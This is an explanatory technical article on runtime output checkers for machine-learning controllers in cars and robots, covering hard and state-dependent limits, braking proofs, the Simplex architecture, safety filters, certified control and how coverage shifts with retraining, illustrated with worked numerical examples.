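# Output checkers for machine-learning controllers: hard limits, comparison with past data, and monitor models

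## What an output checker does and where it sits

An output checker tests the commands of a machine-learning controller before they reach the rest of a machine. This controller, called the primary controller, is a program that learned from data how to turn sensor readings into steering angles, speeds or valve settings. Engineers use such programs in cars, robots, aircraft and cooling plants. If a command fails the test, the checker blocks, trims or replaces it. The older literature on reliable software uses the term "acceptance test" for the same component.

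Better training makes wrong commands rarer but does not eliminate them. *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021) points out that when a model is right 99% of the time, the designer still has to deal with the other 1%, without knowing which inputs will cause the errors. The errors are also not spread evenly across inputs. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building software around learned models, gives the example of an obstacle detector on a driverless train that is 99.99% accurate on average but misses wheelchair users every time. The chapter recommends treating the model as an unreliable part and designing the rest of the system around it.

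### From camera to steering motor

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) round a gentle left-hand bend. The primary controller computes a steering angle of 1 degree from a camera image. The checker confirms that the angle is within its limits and passes it to a low-level controller, which converts it into an electrical signal that drives the steering motor. The sequence repeats a fraction of a second later.

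Now low sun strikes the lens and the primary controller outputs 10 degrees. The sideways acceleration of a car in a turn is roughly v² × tan(δ) / L, where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles. At 20 metres per second, with L at 2.7 metres, 1 degree gives about 2.6 m/s², which is normal in a bend. Ten degrees would need 26 m/s², more than twice what road tyres can supply, so the car slides. At 2 metres per second, the same 10 degrees gives about 0.26 m/s², and drivers routinely use it in car parks. A fixed limit on the angle cannot block the first case and allow the second, so the checker needs a state-dependent limit, one whose value changes with measured conditions such as speed.

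The steering command may go to other programs as well as the steering motor. One might estimate the car's position from its speed and steering angle, and another might slow the car for bends. If the controller wrongly outputs 10 degrees, the position estimate shifts left, the speed program brakes for a bend that is not there, and the next steering command is based on a false position. *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report for NASA, describes the general case, in which incorrect information disrupts later processing, which produces more incorrect information. A checker at the primary controller's output stops the wrong value before the other programs read it.

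*Demonstrating HOUND* (2023) describes a low-cost off-road research car with this layout. Commands go from a high-level controller to a low-level one, then to a board that drives the motor and steering. In autonomous mode, a person uses the throttle to set a maximum wheel speed. They can lower it when a collision looks likely and raise it slowly as they gain confidence in a new controller. The software also publishes this limit on a separate channel in case the high-level controller needs it.

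Where the checker sits determines what it can catch. If it tests a car's steering command and the motor then jams, the car leaves the road even though the command passed the check. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a train whose checker sits further along. It reads a gyroscope instead of the learned controller's speed commands, and brakes if the train leans dangerously in a curve. It can respond to both a bad command and a faulty motor, but only once the train has begun to lean.

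### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and it can lie dormant until an input activates it.

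In the car, the fault might be a shortage of low-sun images in the training data. It lies dormant on cloudy days. When the sun activates it, the value of 10 degrees in the computer's memory is an error. Once the primary controller delivers that value, the controller has failed. For the car as a whole, the value is still an internal error, and the car fails only if it departs from its proper path. An output checker acts between these two points to stop a component's failure from becoming a failure of the whole machine.

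The word "adjudged" matters more for learned programs than for written ones. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually identify a line of code as the fault, although Melliar-Smith notes that several changes might have prevented the same failure, so choosing one takes judgement. A trained model has no such line. Myllyaho and colleagues describe machine-learning systems as faulty "not by design, but by paradigm", since a statistical approximation will be wrong on some inputs even if nobody made a mistake building it. The checker therefore has to test for the error in the number itself, without knowing the cause.

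A system can detect errors well but recover from them badly. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish three ways of recovering. Rollback returns the system to a state saved before the error. Rollforward moves it to a new state free of detected errors. Compensation uses spare information or parts to mask the error. They warn that compensation that runs all the time without error detection can hide a steady loss of protection until none is left. A checker that silently trims a command every few seconds could hide a worsening controller in the same way, which is a good reason to record every intervention.

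### Three kinds of checker

Myllyaho and colleagues define an output checker as a component that detects errors by assessing a model's outputs and keeps them from spreading to other parts of the system. They name three ways to assess the outputs.

The simplest output checker is a hard limit, a bound on a command or its rate of change that holds whatever the primary controller outputs. Myllyaho and colleagues give the example of a Renault Twizy, an electric vehicle that Prado, Michałek and Auat Cheein drove over grass and mud for *Machine-learning based approaches for self-tuning trajectory tracking controllers under terrain changes* (2018). Learning methods retuned the vehicle's motion controller as it repeated a route, so that it followed the path more closely on changing ground. According to Myllyaho and colleagues, the software capped speed and steering angle at fixed values. Prado and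 colleagues report tracking errors up to 18% smaller than with efficient manual tuning, and up to 15% less control effort, but these figures measure the effect of the tuning rather than the caps. Myllyaho and colleagues complain that research papers often mention a protective measure in a sentence and never return to it. The Twizy is therefore evidence that engineers use hard limits, but it doesn't show how many accidents the limits prevent.

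A history check compares a command, or a run of commands, with recorded earlier ones. If years of driving records contain no jump from 1 to 10 degrees within a tenth of a second at motorway speed, the checker can reject such a jump without a formula for tyre grip. However, it may also reject an emergency swerve that is rare in the records but exactly right. It can miss a slow drift towards the verge, because every command in the drift may look ordinary. The software architects whom Myllyaho and colleagues interviewed preferred to compare whole distributions of outputs over time and had little enthusiasm for judging single outputs.

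A monitor model is a second trained model that judges whether the primary controller is failing or about to fail. It can in principle detect patterns that nobody knows how to write as a rule. It also makes mistakes, which matter most when they coincide with the primary controller's. *Planning for Mistakes* argues that both models are much less likely to be wrong together if they are largely independent and trained for different tasks, but warns that models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. A monitor trained on the same sunny-day images as the primary controller may pass the 10-degree command for the same reason the controller produced it.

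### The recovery block

Acceptance tests predate machine-learning controllers by decades. Brian Randell of Newcastle University introduced them in 1975 as part of a design called the recovery block, as *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) recounts. Engineers already had ways to tolerate hardware failures. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), a reprint of the original paper, addressed the harder problem of errors caused by design mistakes that remain in software after testing.

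In the procedure Melliar-Smith describes, the computer runs a primary routine and then evaluates the acceptance test, a true-or-false expression that changes none of the program's data. If the result passes, the program continues. If the result fails, or if the routine crashes or overruns its time limit, the computer restores every changed variable to the value it had before the routine began and runs an alternate, a different routine for the same job. If the last alternate fails, the block counts as failed, and recovery moves up to the larger block that contains it.

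The test only has to establish that a result is acceptable, not that it is correct. In one of Melliar-Smith's examples, the acceptance test for a sorting routine checks that the output is in order and has the same sum as the input, because checking that every original number is still present would take more computation. The list 3, 1, 2 could therefore come back as 2, 2, 2 and pass. Steering is similar, since a range of angles will keep a car in its lane and the checker only has to check that the chosen angle is within that range. If the checker could work out the best angle itself, there would be little need for the primary controller.

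Melliar-Smith also reports a suggestion from NASA staff that suits learned controllers well. The first version of a flight-control program would be simple and safe after expensive validation, but it would give a poor ride and poor fuel economy. Engineers could keep that version and its validated acceptance test as the alternate, and run newer programs only as the primary. The Simplex architecture works in much the same way, with a decision module that switches control from an unproven controller to a simple, trusted one.

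Restoring the state does not carry over to physical machines, because a computer can reset a variable to its old value but cannot put a car back where it was two seconds ago. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a train collision, after which repairs can undo the structural damage but nothing can undo a death. The acceptance test therefore has to come before the actuator, where a bad command can still be discarded without harm. The machine keeps moving during the test. At 20 metres per second, a car covers 2 metres during a check and recalculation lasting a tenth of a second, and the alternate has to start from the new position. If several interacting processes have not coordinated how they recover, a single error can also make them lose all their ability to do so, which Randell and Xu call the domino effect.

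### What happens after a rejection

A physical system usually can't be rolled back to an earlier state, so it needs a fallback action that it can take from its current state. Each of the usual fallbacks is dangerous in some circumstances.

| Response | What the system does | When the response is itself dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Withholds the command | The machine needs a fresh command at every moment, as a car does in a bend |
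| Clip | Substitutes the nearest permitted value | The command had the wrong direction, so a smaller dose still leads to the barrier |
| Hold the last value | Repeats the last accepted command | Conditions change, as when the bend ends and the wheels stay turned |
| Switch controller | Hands over to a simpler controller | The handover comes too late, or both controllers rely on the same broken sensor |
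| Stop | Brakes or shuts down | Stopping is unsafe, as in a fast lane, or impossible, as in flight |
| Alert a person | Asks a human to take over | The person has too little time, or no longer pays attention to warnings |

Clipping limits the size of a wrong command but doesn't correct it, as the example car shows. Suppose the checker cuts the false 10-degree steering command to a cap of 2 degrees. The tyres now hold, but the car turns about twice as sharply as the bend requires. The extra sideways acceleration, about 2.6 m/s², carries the car nearly 3 metres off its line in a second and a half, which is most of the width of a lane. The cap prevents a skid, but another part of the system has to detect within that time that the car is going the wrong way.

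Whether a person can serve as the fallback also depends on the time available. In *Planning for Mistakes*, a driverless train prompts a human operator, possibly a remote one, if an obstacle has not moved off the track within twenty seconds. That wait is sensible for a train standing in front of the obstacle, but the example car would travel 400 metres in the same time. The chapter adds that frequent prompts tire people until they dismiss the prompts unread. Sometimes it is better to keep running in a reduced mode than to stop or hand over control. If the train's laser range-finder fails, for example, it can continue on its cameras at lower speed, keeping a larger distance from possible obstacles.

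### Counting what a checker catches

Each check has one of four outcomes. The checker can pass a safe command (a correct pass) or stop it (a false alarm), and it can stop a dangerous command (a correct intervention) or pass it (a miss). Melliar-Smith observes that a log of rejections helps engineers find the unnecessary ones, while wrong results that passed the test are harder to find because nothing marked them at the time. But with physical machines, telling a correct intervention from a false alarm takes a simulation or an expert's judgement, because nobody sees what the rejected command would have done.

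Coverage is the share of the primary controller's dangerous failures that the checker detects and prevents from causing harm. Avižienis and colleagues treat it as a conditional probability, the chance that a protective technique works given that the error or fault has occurred. For an output checker it splits into two factors:

coverage = P(detection, given a dangerous failure) × P(no harm, given detection)

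The second factor, whether the fallback averts harm, is easy to forget. Suppose a controller issues a million commands, of which 100 are dangerous, each a separate incident. The checker detects 90 of them, and the fallback averts harm in 81 of those 90. Detection is 90% and coverage is 81%. If one failure spans many commands, as it would while the sun stays in the lens, the whole episode should be counted as one incident, because stopping 19 of 20 bad commands is not a success if the other one steers the car into a wall.

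Suppose the checker also wrongly rejects one safe command in a thousand. It then raises about 1,000 false alarms alongside the 90 correct interventions, so more than nine in ten interventions are needless. Each false alarm may trigger a fallback with its own dangers, such as hard braking in front of a lorry. Tightening a limit usually increases both detections and false alarms, so reporting only one of them gives an incomplete result.

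A coverage figure also applies only to a particular class of faults. Avižienis and colleagues attribute shortfalls in coverage to mistakes in the protective mechanism itself and to faults in operation that differ from the ones its designers assumed. For example, a history check built to catch sudden jumps may stop every jump in its test set but miss the gradual drift when a camera has slipped slightly on its mount and causes the controller to steer the car a little further left each minute.

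## Proofs: what limits on speed, steering and braking can guarantee

For some hard limits, engineers can prove that no command from the primary controller will cause one particular kind of accident, instead of estimating coverage from tests, provided that certain assumptions about the machine and its surroundings hold. The proof deals with the checker and the physics of the machine and allows the primary controller to output anything, so the difficulty lies in the assumptions. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that such a proof gets no harder when the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it after every change to the controller.

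### Fixed limits and rate limits

A fixed limit takes one line of arithmetic to enforce. If a command u must stay between −1 and 1, the checker passes on max(−1, min(1, u)), so 0.4 stays 0.4 and 7 becomes 1. The output cannot leave the range, whatever the primary controller does. Hobbs and colleagues call this hard clamping. They also describe smooth clamping, which uses a curve such as tanh(u) that flattens towards the limit. Smooth clamping avoids an abrupt change in the machine's response, but it also alters commands that were already within the range (0.4 becomes 0.38).

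A rate limit bounds how fast a command may change. If the steering angle may change by at most 5 degrees per second and the primary controller's command jumps from 1 degree to 10, the checker turns the jump into a ramp that lasts 1.8 seconds. That gives a driver or another program some time to react, but the angle still reaches 10 degrees if neither does. At 20 metres per second, tyres that can supply 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration lose their grip at about 3.2 degrees, less than half a second into the ramp. Because a rate limit only delays a wrong command, the checker must also limit the steering angle itself.

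### Steering limits that fall with speed

Steering by 10 degrees is routine in a car park but disastrous on a fast road, as the earlier example of the low sun showed, so the checker's steering limit must depend on speed. The limit follows from the formula for sideways acceleration, a = v² tan(δ)/L, where v is the speed, δ is the wheel angle and L is the wheelbase. If sideways acceleration is capped at 3 m/s² and the wheelbase is 2.8 metres, the largest permitted wheel angle satisfies tan(δ) = 3L/v² = 8.4/v², with v in metres per second.

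| Speed | Largest permitted wheel angle | Radius of the tightest turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 18.6° | 8.3 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 4.8° | 33 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 1.2° | 133 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 0.53° | 300 m |

No single steering limit works for all four speeds in the table. A fixed limit of 18.6 degrees would allow a command at 30 metres per second that requires a lateral acceleration of 108 m/s², more than ten times what road tyres can supply. A fixed limit of 0.53 degrees would respect the cap at all four speeds, but the car's tightest turn would have a radius of 300 metres, too wide for a street corner.

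The cap of 3 m/s² comes from UN Regulation 79, the international rule on steering equipment, which the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/01* (2021) reprints. The cap applies to systems that help car drivers stay in lane. The regulation also limits sideways jerk, the rate at which sideways acceleration changes, to an average of 5 m/s³ over half a second. The driver must be able to overpower the system with no more than 50 newtons of force. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the UN body that writes vehicle rules, covers newer driver-assistance systems that may exceed the limits in Regulation 79.

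Such a cap sets a minimum time for any wrong swerve. At a steady 3 m/s², a car that was driving straight moves 1 metre sideways in √(2/3) = 0.82 seconds. If the jerk can never exceed 5 m/s³, the acceleration takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 3 m/s², during which the car moves only 0.18 metres. It covers the other 0.82 metres in half a second more, for a total of 1.10 seconds. (The regulation averages the jerk, so it would permit a slightly quicker start.)

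The extra 0.28 seconds helps a driver who has to correct a wrong swerve, but it also delays a right one by the same amount. At 30 metres per second, a car needs about 24 metres of road to move 1 metre aside without the jerk cap and 33 metres with it. The cap could therefore cause a car to hit a ladder that falls off a van 28 metres ahead.

### A braking limit and its proof

Steering limits of this kind bound how violently a car can move, but they don't rule out a collision. A stronger result is possible for braking.

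Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. The checker runs every T seconds, and the brakes can always slow the car at a rate of at least b. When the primary controller asks for an acceleration a, the checker accepts it only if

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ d

and otherwise brakes at b. The first two terms are the distance the car covers during the step. The last is the distance it would then need to stop from its new speed. (If the command would itself stop the car within the step, the checker uses the distance to that stop instead.)

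A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with b = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, receives a request to accelerate at 2 m/s². It would cover 1.51 metres during the step and reach 15.2 m/s, then need 23.10 metres to stop, for a total of 24.6 metres. The checker accepts the command at d = 25 metres and refuses it at 24.5. After the refusal, the car brakes from 15 m/s and stops in 22.5 metres, with 2 metres to spare.

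The proof that this always works is by induction, which means showing that a property holds at the start and that each step preserves it. The property here is that the car can stop in the distance it has left: v²/(2b) ≤ d. If it holds at the start of a step, there are two cases.

- The checker accepts the command. At the end of the step the speed is v + aT and the remaining distance is d − vT − aT²/2. The inequality that the checker tested is exactly the statement that the car can stop from the new speed in the new distance.
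- The checker refuses the command and brakes at b. The car uses up part of its stopping distance and the remaining distance shrinks by the same amount, so the car can still stop.

In both cases the property holds at the start of the next step, so it holds at every step for as long as the car drives. Because the car only moves forwards and has not reached the obstacle at the end of any step, it cannot have reached it during a step either. The argument doesn't depend on how the primary controller behaves, so the car would stop in time even if the commands were random.

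*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves a more general version, using a program that checks every step of the proof. The obstacle may be a car moving in the same lane, and the checker's car may react at irregular intervals of up to T and brake harder than the guaranteed minimum. For a stationary obstacle, the paper's condition rearranges into the one above. For a car ahead, the required gap shrinks by the distance that car needs to stop when braking as hard as it can. If that car is also doing 15 m/s and could brake at 8 m/s², it would stop in 14.1 metres, so the gap needed for the same request falls from 24.6 metres to 10.6.

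### What happens when an assumption is false

The checker relies on three numbers that it cannot prove correct: the distance to the obstacle, the braking available and the length of the step. The table shows what happens after the command that the checker accepted at 25 metres if one of these numbers is wrong and the other two are right. In each case the car brakes as hard as it can after the first step.

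| Assumption | What is actually true | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| The obstacle is 25 m away | It is 24 m away | 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) |
| The brakes deliver 5 m/s² | They deliver 4 m/s² | 6.6 m/s (24 km/h) |
| The next check comes after 0.1 s | It comes after 0.3 s | 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) |

Engineers can guard against each error by assuming the worst. They can subtract the sensor's largest error from d, set b to the deceleration the brakes achieve on a wet road, and set T to the longest time the computer can take for one step. Each allowance makes the checker intervene earlier, which causes more false alarms. UNECE also uses the value of 5 m/s² chosen here for driver assistance, where it treats a risk of collision as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid it.

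The assumptions can also depend on each other. A tyre has limited grip, which turning and slowing share. On a wet road where the tyres can supply 5 m/s² in total, a car cornering at 3 m/s² has only about 4 m/s² left for braking (√(25 − 9) = 4). A steering limit and a braking limit that are each correct on their own could therefore fail when the car turns and brakes at the same time.

### The Simplex architecture

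The braking checker combines a test with a simple fallback action, full braking. The Simplex architecture applies the same idea to machines that cannot simply brake, falling back on a simple, trusted controller instead. Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described it in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, as Crenshaw recounts in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008).

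*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a sorting program. An acceptance test that only compares sums can pass a list with the wrong numbers in it. Sha prevents this by making the fast, unproven sorter work through a small verified program that lets it rearrange items but not change, add or delete any. The checker then only has to confirm that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the sorter runs out of time, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead.

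Control commands are harder to judge, because there is often no way to tell whether one is correct. Sha asks an easier question instead: if the machine carries out this command, will it still be in a state that the simple controller can handle? If so, the command is allowed without proof that it is correct.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. In the braking example, it contains every combination of speed and distance for which v²/(2b) ≤ d. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but braking at 5 m/s² it would need about 200 metres to stop. The decision module has to switch while the machine is still inside the recoverable region, because waiting for a violation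 would always be too late.

For most machines, no formula as simple as the one for braking gives the region. Engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and never rises while the simple controller is running. If every state with a value below 10 is safe, a machine that starts below 10 under the simple controller will stay below 10. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that a standard calculation finds both the simple controller and the switching rule when the machine's equations and limits are linear, but that no direct method exists when they are not. Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, a related kind of proof, to find the region for machines that mix continuous motion with sudden changes of mode.

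Once the region is known, Sha writes, designers must still prove that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have assumed. His example is the Boeing 777, which backs up its sophisticated normal controller with a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the same design to neural networks that control a pendulum and a small rover.

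The guarantee covers software faults much better than physical ones. A failed brake line changes b and therefore the shape of the recoverable region, but the decision module keeps using the old region. More generally, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the machine responds, so the original design may no longer work. Guaranteeing that the machine eventually returns to safety also doesn't ensure that it returns in time. Adhikary and Dey (2026) observe in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing the backup controller set no deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

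### Black-Box Simplex

A proof about the backup controller may be too hard to produce if that controller is complicated, as it would be for a group of aircraft that have to avoid one another. Mehmood and colleagues remove the need for that proof. Their design allows both controllers to be wrong because its checker tests a complete plan each time.

At every step, the primary controller proposes one command. The backup controller then builds a plan that begins with this command and ends in a permanently safe state, such as standing still. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the module stores it and sends its first command to the machine. If the plan is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the module discards the plan and sends the next command from the last plan it stored.

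In the braking example, the first plan might be "accelerate at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second, then brake at 5 m/s² until stationary". The plan needs 24.6 metres and the obstacle is 25 metres away, so the module stores the plan and the car accelerates. A step later, the car is 23.5 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 15.2 m/s, and the primary controller outputs 2 m/s² again. The new plan would need 25.2 metres, so the module rejects it and the car carries out the next command in the stored plan, which is to brake.

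The proof is again by induction. The machine starts with a stored safe plan. The module replaces that plan only with another safe one, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after its first command has run. A faulty backup controller can make the module reject good commands, but it cannot cause a crash. Mehmood and colleagues point out that a module that rejects everything is also safe, so they also prove that the primary controller keeps full control if its commands always leave some safe plan available, the backup always finds such a plan, and the module accepts every safe plan.

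The method is practical only if the simulation finishes in time. For seven simulated robots crossing a circle, a laptop needed about 2 milliseconds per check, even when the check covered every position that small disturbances might produce. For F-16 aircraft, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. In one simulated encounter, two of three F-16s came within 175 feet of each other under an existing collision-avoidance method built on neural networks, while Black-Box Simplex kept them 1,602 feet apart. But the guarantee depends on an accurate model of the machine, and the F-16 simulations could not test the model's accuracy because they used the same equations to move the aircraft and to test the plans.

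### Safety filters

A Simplex design hands over control completely, which can make a ride jerky. A safety filter makes the smallest change that keeps the machine safe. The usual way to build one is with a barrier function, written h, which measures how much safety margin remains. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. The filter allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. With α = 1 per second, the margin may shrink at 10 metres per second when 10 metres remain, but only at 1 metre per second when 1 metre remains. It can approach zero but never pass it.

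For the car, the margin is the distance left over after an emergency stop, h = d − v²/(2b). As the car moves, d falls at the rate v, and the stopping distance grows at the rate va/b. Putting both into the condition and rearranging gives a limit on the acceleration:

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s with b = 5 m/s² and α = 1, and the primary controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². When the obstacle is 50 metres away, the limit is 4.2 m/s² and the command passes unchanged. At 30 metres the margin is 7.5 metres and the limit is −2.5 m/s², so the filter brakes gently. At 22.5 metres the margin is zero and the limit is −5 m/s², or full braking. The step-by-step test described earlier would have allowed the 2 m/s² command until the car was less than 25 metres away and then braked hard. The filter intervenes sooner and more smoothly, so it also changes some safe commands.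 A larger α delays the intervention and makes it sharper.

In this example a permitted command always exists, because full braking satisfies the limit whenever h is zero or more. With several commands and several obstacles, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted command closest to the request. Mehmood and colleagues warn that the method can be unsafe if the problem has no solution or the solver finds a poor one. The condition also assumes continuous correction, but a real computer updates its command every few milliseconds, so the designer has to add a margin for the motion between updates.

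### From a verified model to a running check

Prebet and colleagues use ModelPlex, a method that derives the running check from the verified model. A programmer therefore doesn't have to type the inequality by hand, where a mistake could void the proof's guarantee.

They explain it with a very simple car whose controller chooses its velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The car has to stay at a positive position p. The engineer first permits any v for which p + Tv > 0, and a proof then shows that every controller limited to these choices keeps p positive for ever. From this model, ModelPlex derives a formula that compares the values before and after the controller has run. It checks that the controller has not changed the position, that the new velocity satisfies p + Tv > 0 and that the clock has been reset. With p at 2 metres and T at 0.5 seconds, a velocity of −3 m/s passes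 because the car would end at 0.5 metres, and −5 m/s fails because it would end at −0.5 metres. The proof covers any controller whose output passes the formula, even if nobody can inspect the controller.

For the highway car, Prebet and colleagues used the derived formula in two ways. A monitor replaced each command that failed the formula's check with a fallback, and a shield chose the neural network's highest-ranked action that passed. They tested a network trained in simulation behind cars that rarely braked hard. When the car in front made an emergency stop, the network alone crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs, but it never crashed with either the monitor or the shield. All the runs started from states in which a crash was avoidable, as the proof requires.

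They also trained a second network on many more emergency stops, and it had no crashes in 1,000 test runs without a checker. A mathematical search of its possible inputs still found 11,059 regions in which it chose a forbidden action. Simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car. The test runs had missed these dangerous situations, which is a good reason to keep the checker even on a controller that tests well.

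The same work shows that a correct proof can describe a system that behaves differently from the one being controlled. In the written specification, "brake" meant that the car slows down. In the simulator's original settings, it lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 would lower its target to 15 and speed up. The researchers had to change the settings and train new networks before the proof applied. They also found a few crashes that happened even under full braking, which the proof rules out. These occurred because the simulator calculated motion in steps that were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps.

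### What the proofs leave out

A proof covers only the accident its author specified, so a command can stay within every limit and still do harm. A car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.85 metres on each side. If the primary controller steers towards oncoming traffic at exactly 3 m/s², with the jerk cap in force, the car reaches the lane line in about a second. The steering limit guarantees that the car doesn't skid on the way, which helps a good deal if an alert driver is holding the wheel but very little if nobody is.

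Braking has a similar gap, because the test for an obstacle ahead never rules out hard braking, even with a lorry close behind. Prebet and colleagues also prove a condition for a car behind, where the fallback is to accelerate. But they prove the two cases separately, each with only one other car. When there is traffic both in front and behind, the two fallbacks conflict, and neither proof shows which to choose.

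A checker must also handle a controller that fails to act. A fixed limit on acceleration always accepts a command of zero, which keeps the car at its current speed, even when the car ought to brake. The state-dependent limit rejects that command when the distance is too short. But if the primary controller crashes and sends no command at all, a checker that runs only when a command arrives will never run, so the checker needs its own clock and a default action. Even then, the proof shows only that the car does not hit the obstacle, so it would still hold for a car that stopped on a level crossing and stayed there.

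Wrong sensor data is the most serious gap for learned controllers, because many of their mistakes begin in perception. The d in the braking formula usually comes from software that interprets camera images or laser scans. If that software misses a pedestrian, the primary controller accelerates and the checker, which uses the same data, allows it. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) criticizes Simplex for providing a simple alternative to the complicated controller but not to the complicated perception software, even though perception in a self-driving car is harder and more prone to error than control.

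Jackson and colleagues argue that giving a car's checker its own simple perception does not solve this problem, because such a checker cannot be simple enough to verify, leave safe driving alone and catch real dangers all at once. For example, a laser scanner measures distance by timing reflections, and snowflakes reflect its beam. A checker that brakes whenever 10% of the points are close will brake for snow on an empty road, but one that requires 90% will miss a motorcycle. Adding software that can tell snow from motorcycles would make the checker too complex to verify.

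### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues propose that the primary controller send each command with a certificate, a small selection of sensor readings that shows the command is safe. The checker can test the certificate without interpreting the scene, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which ones to send but cannot invent any.

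For driving straight ahead, the certificate contains laser points spread across the lane. Each point is evidence that nothing blocks the straight line between the scanner and where the beam was reflected. The checker confirms that every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points span the lane from edge to edge and top to bottom, and that no gap between neighbouring points is too large. If these checks pass, no obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance.

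Snow now causes little trouble, because the controller can use software of any complexity to remove the points it identifies as snowflakes before sending the rest. If it removes a real obstacle by mistake, it leaves a hole in the pattern and the certificate fails. The researchers tested both cases on a one-tenth-scale car. The checker accepted certificates while confetti fell in front of the car, and rejected them when a deliberately faulty controller filtered out plastic cables that stood in for fallen branches.

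The checker took 32 lines of code, and the researchers proved by hand that the code meets its specification. The controller's side took 2,162 lines, all but 98 of them in two general-purpose libraries. The researchers demonstrated the checker in experiments but did not count how often it was right. They also left out the signatures in the laser tests on the model car, though a separate timing test, in which signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds, suggests that signatures are fast enough to use.

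A second certificate, for lane markings, gave more mixed results. The controller sends a signed camera image and the lines it has identified as lane markings. The checker tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and whether they match bright edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, the checker caught several wrong lane detections, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds without the checker's help. It also rejected correct lines where the paint had faded or queuing cars hid the markings. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which a car at 30 m/s travels more than 5 metres.

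In one failure of this kind, real cars have nearly hit concrete barriers because a band of sunlight on the barrier looked like a lane line to the camera. Jackson and colleagues imitated this with two strips of tape, one on the floor and one on a raised platform, which looked like an ordinary lane from the car. A certificate that combined the image with laser points exposed the raised strip, because its points did not lie on the ground. But the checker had to rely on the controller's estimate of where the ground was, so the guarantee again depended on some of the complicated perception being correct.

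The laser certificate has a physical limit too. A scanner whose rows are 2 degrees apart leaves 0.87 metres between rows at a distance of 25 metres, roughly the stopping distance in the braking example. A tree trunk half a metre thick, lying across the road, could fit between two rows without touching a beam. The car would then hit the trunk even though the certificate was valid and the proof correct. The checker would also stop for a paper bag, because it cannot tell one from a rock of the same size.

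Certified control also limits the choice of primary controller, which must be able to supply particular sensor readings as justification for its command. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering angles produces no such justification, so an engineer would have to add separate software to build the certificates. If that software fails, the checker stops the car even if it was driving well.

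## Probability: how many failures a checker removes

A proof rules out one kind of accident under stated assumptions. For all the other ways a controller can fail, engineers have to estimate how many failures the checker will stop. The obvious way to turn that estimate into an accident rate is to multiply:

accident rate = rate of dangerous controller failures × (1 − coverage)

If a controller fails dangerously once every 1,000 hours and the checker prevents harm in 99% of those cases, the formula gives one accident every 100,000 hours. The formula is appealing because it reduces testing. To demonstrate this rate directly with 95% confidence, a company would need about 300,000 hours of driving without an accident. To use the formula, it could drive for 20,000 hours and expect about 20 dangerous failures, enough to estimate the failure rate roughly. Engineers could measure the checker's coverage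 separately in simulation. After retraining the controller, they would only have to measure its failure rate again.

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) sets out this reasoning and calls it "illusory". A checker's coverage depends on the controller it monitors, so a figure measured with last month's controller may be wrong for this month's.

### The same checker with a retrained controller

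Suppose a checker stops 95% of type A failures, such as sudden jumps in the steering angle, and 20% of type B failures, such as slow drifts towards the verge. The table shows what happens when retraining the controller removes most of the jumps but adds a drift.

| Per 1,000 hours | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Type A failures | 8 | 1 |
| Type B failures | 2 | 3 |
| All dangerous failures | 10 | 4 |
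| Accidents from type A | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Accidents from type B | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| All accidents | 2.0 | 2.45 |
| Coverage | 80% | 39% |

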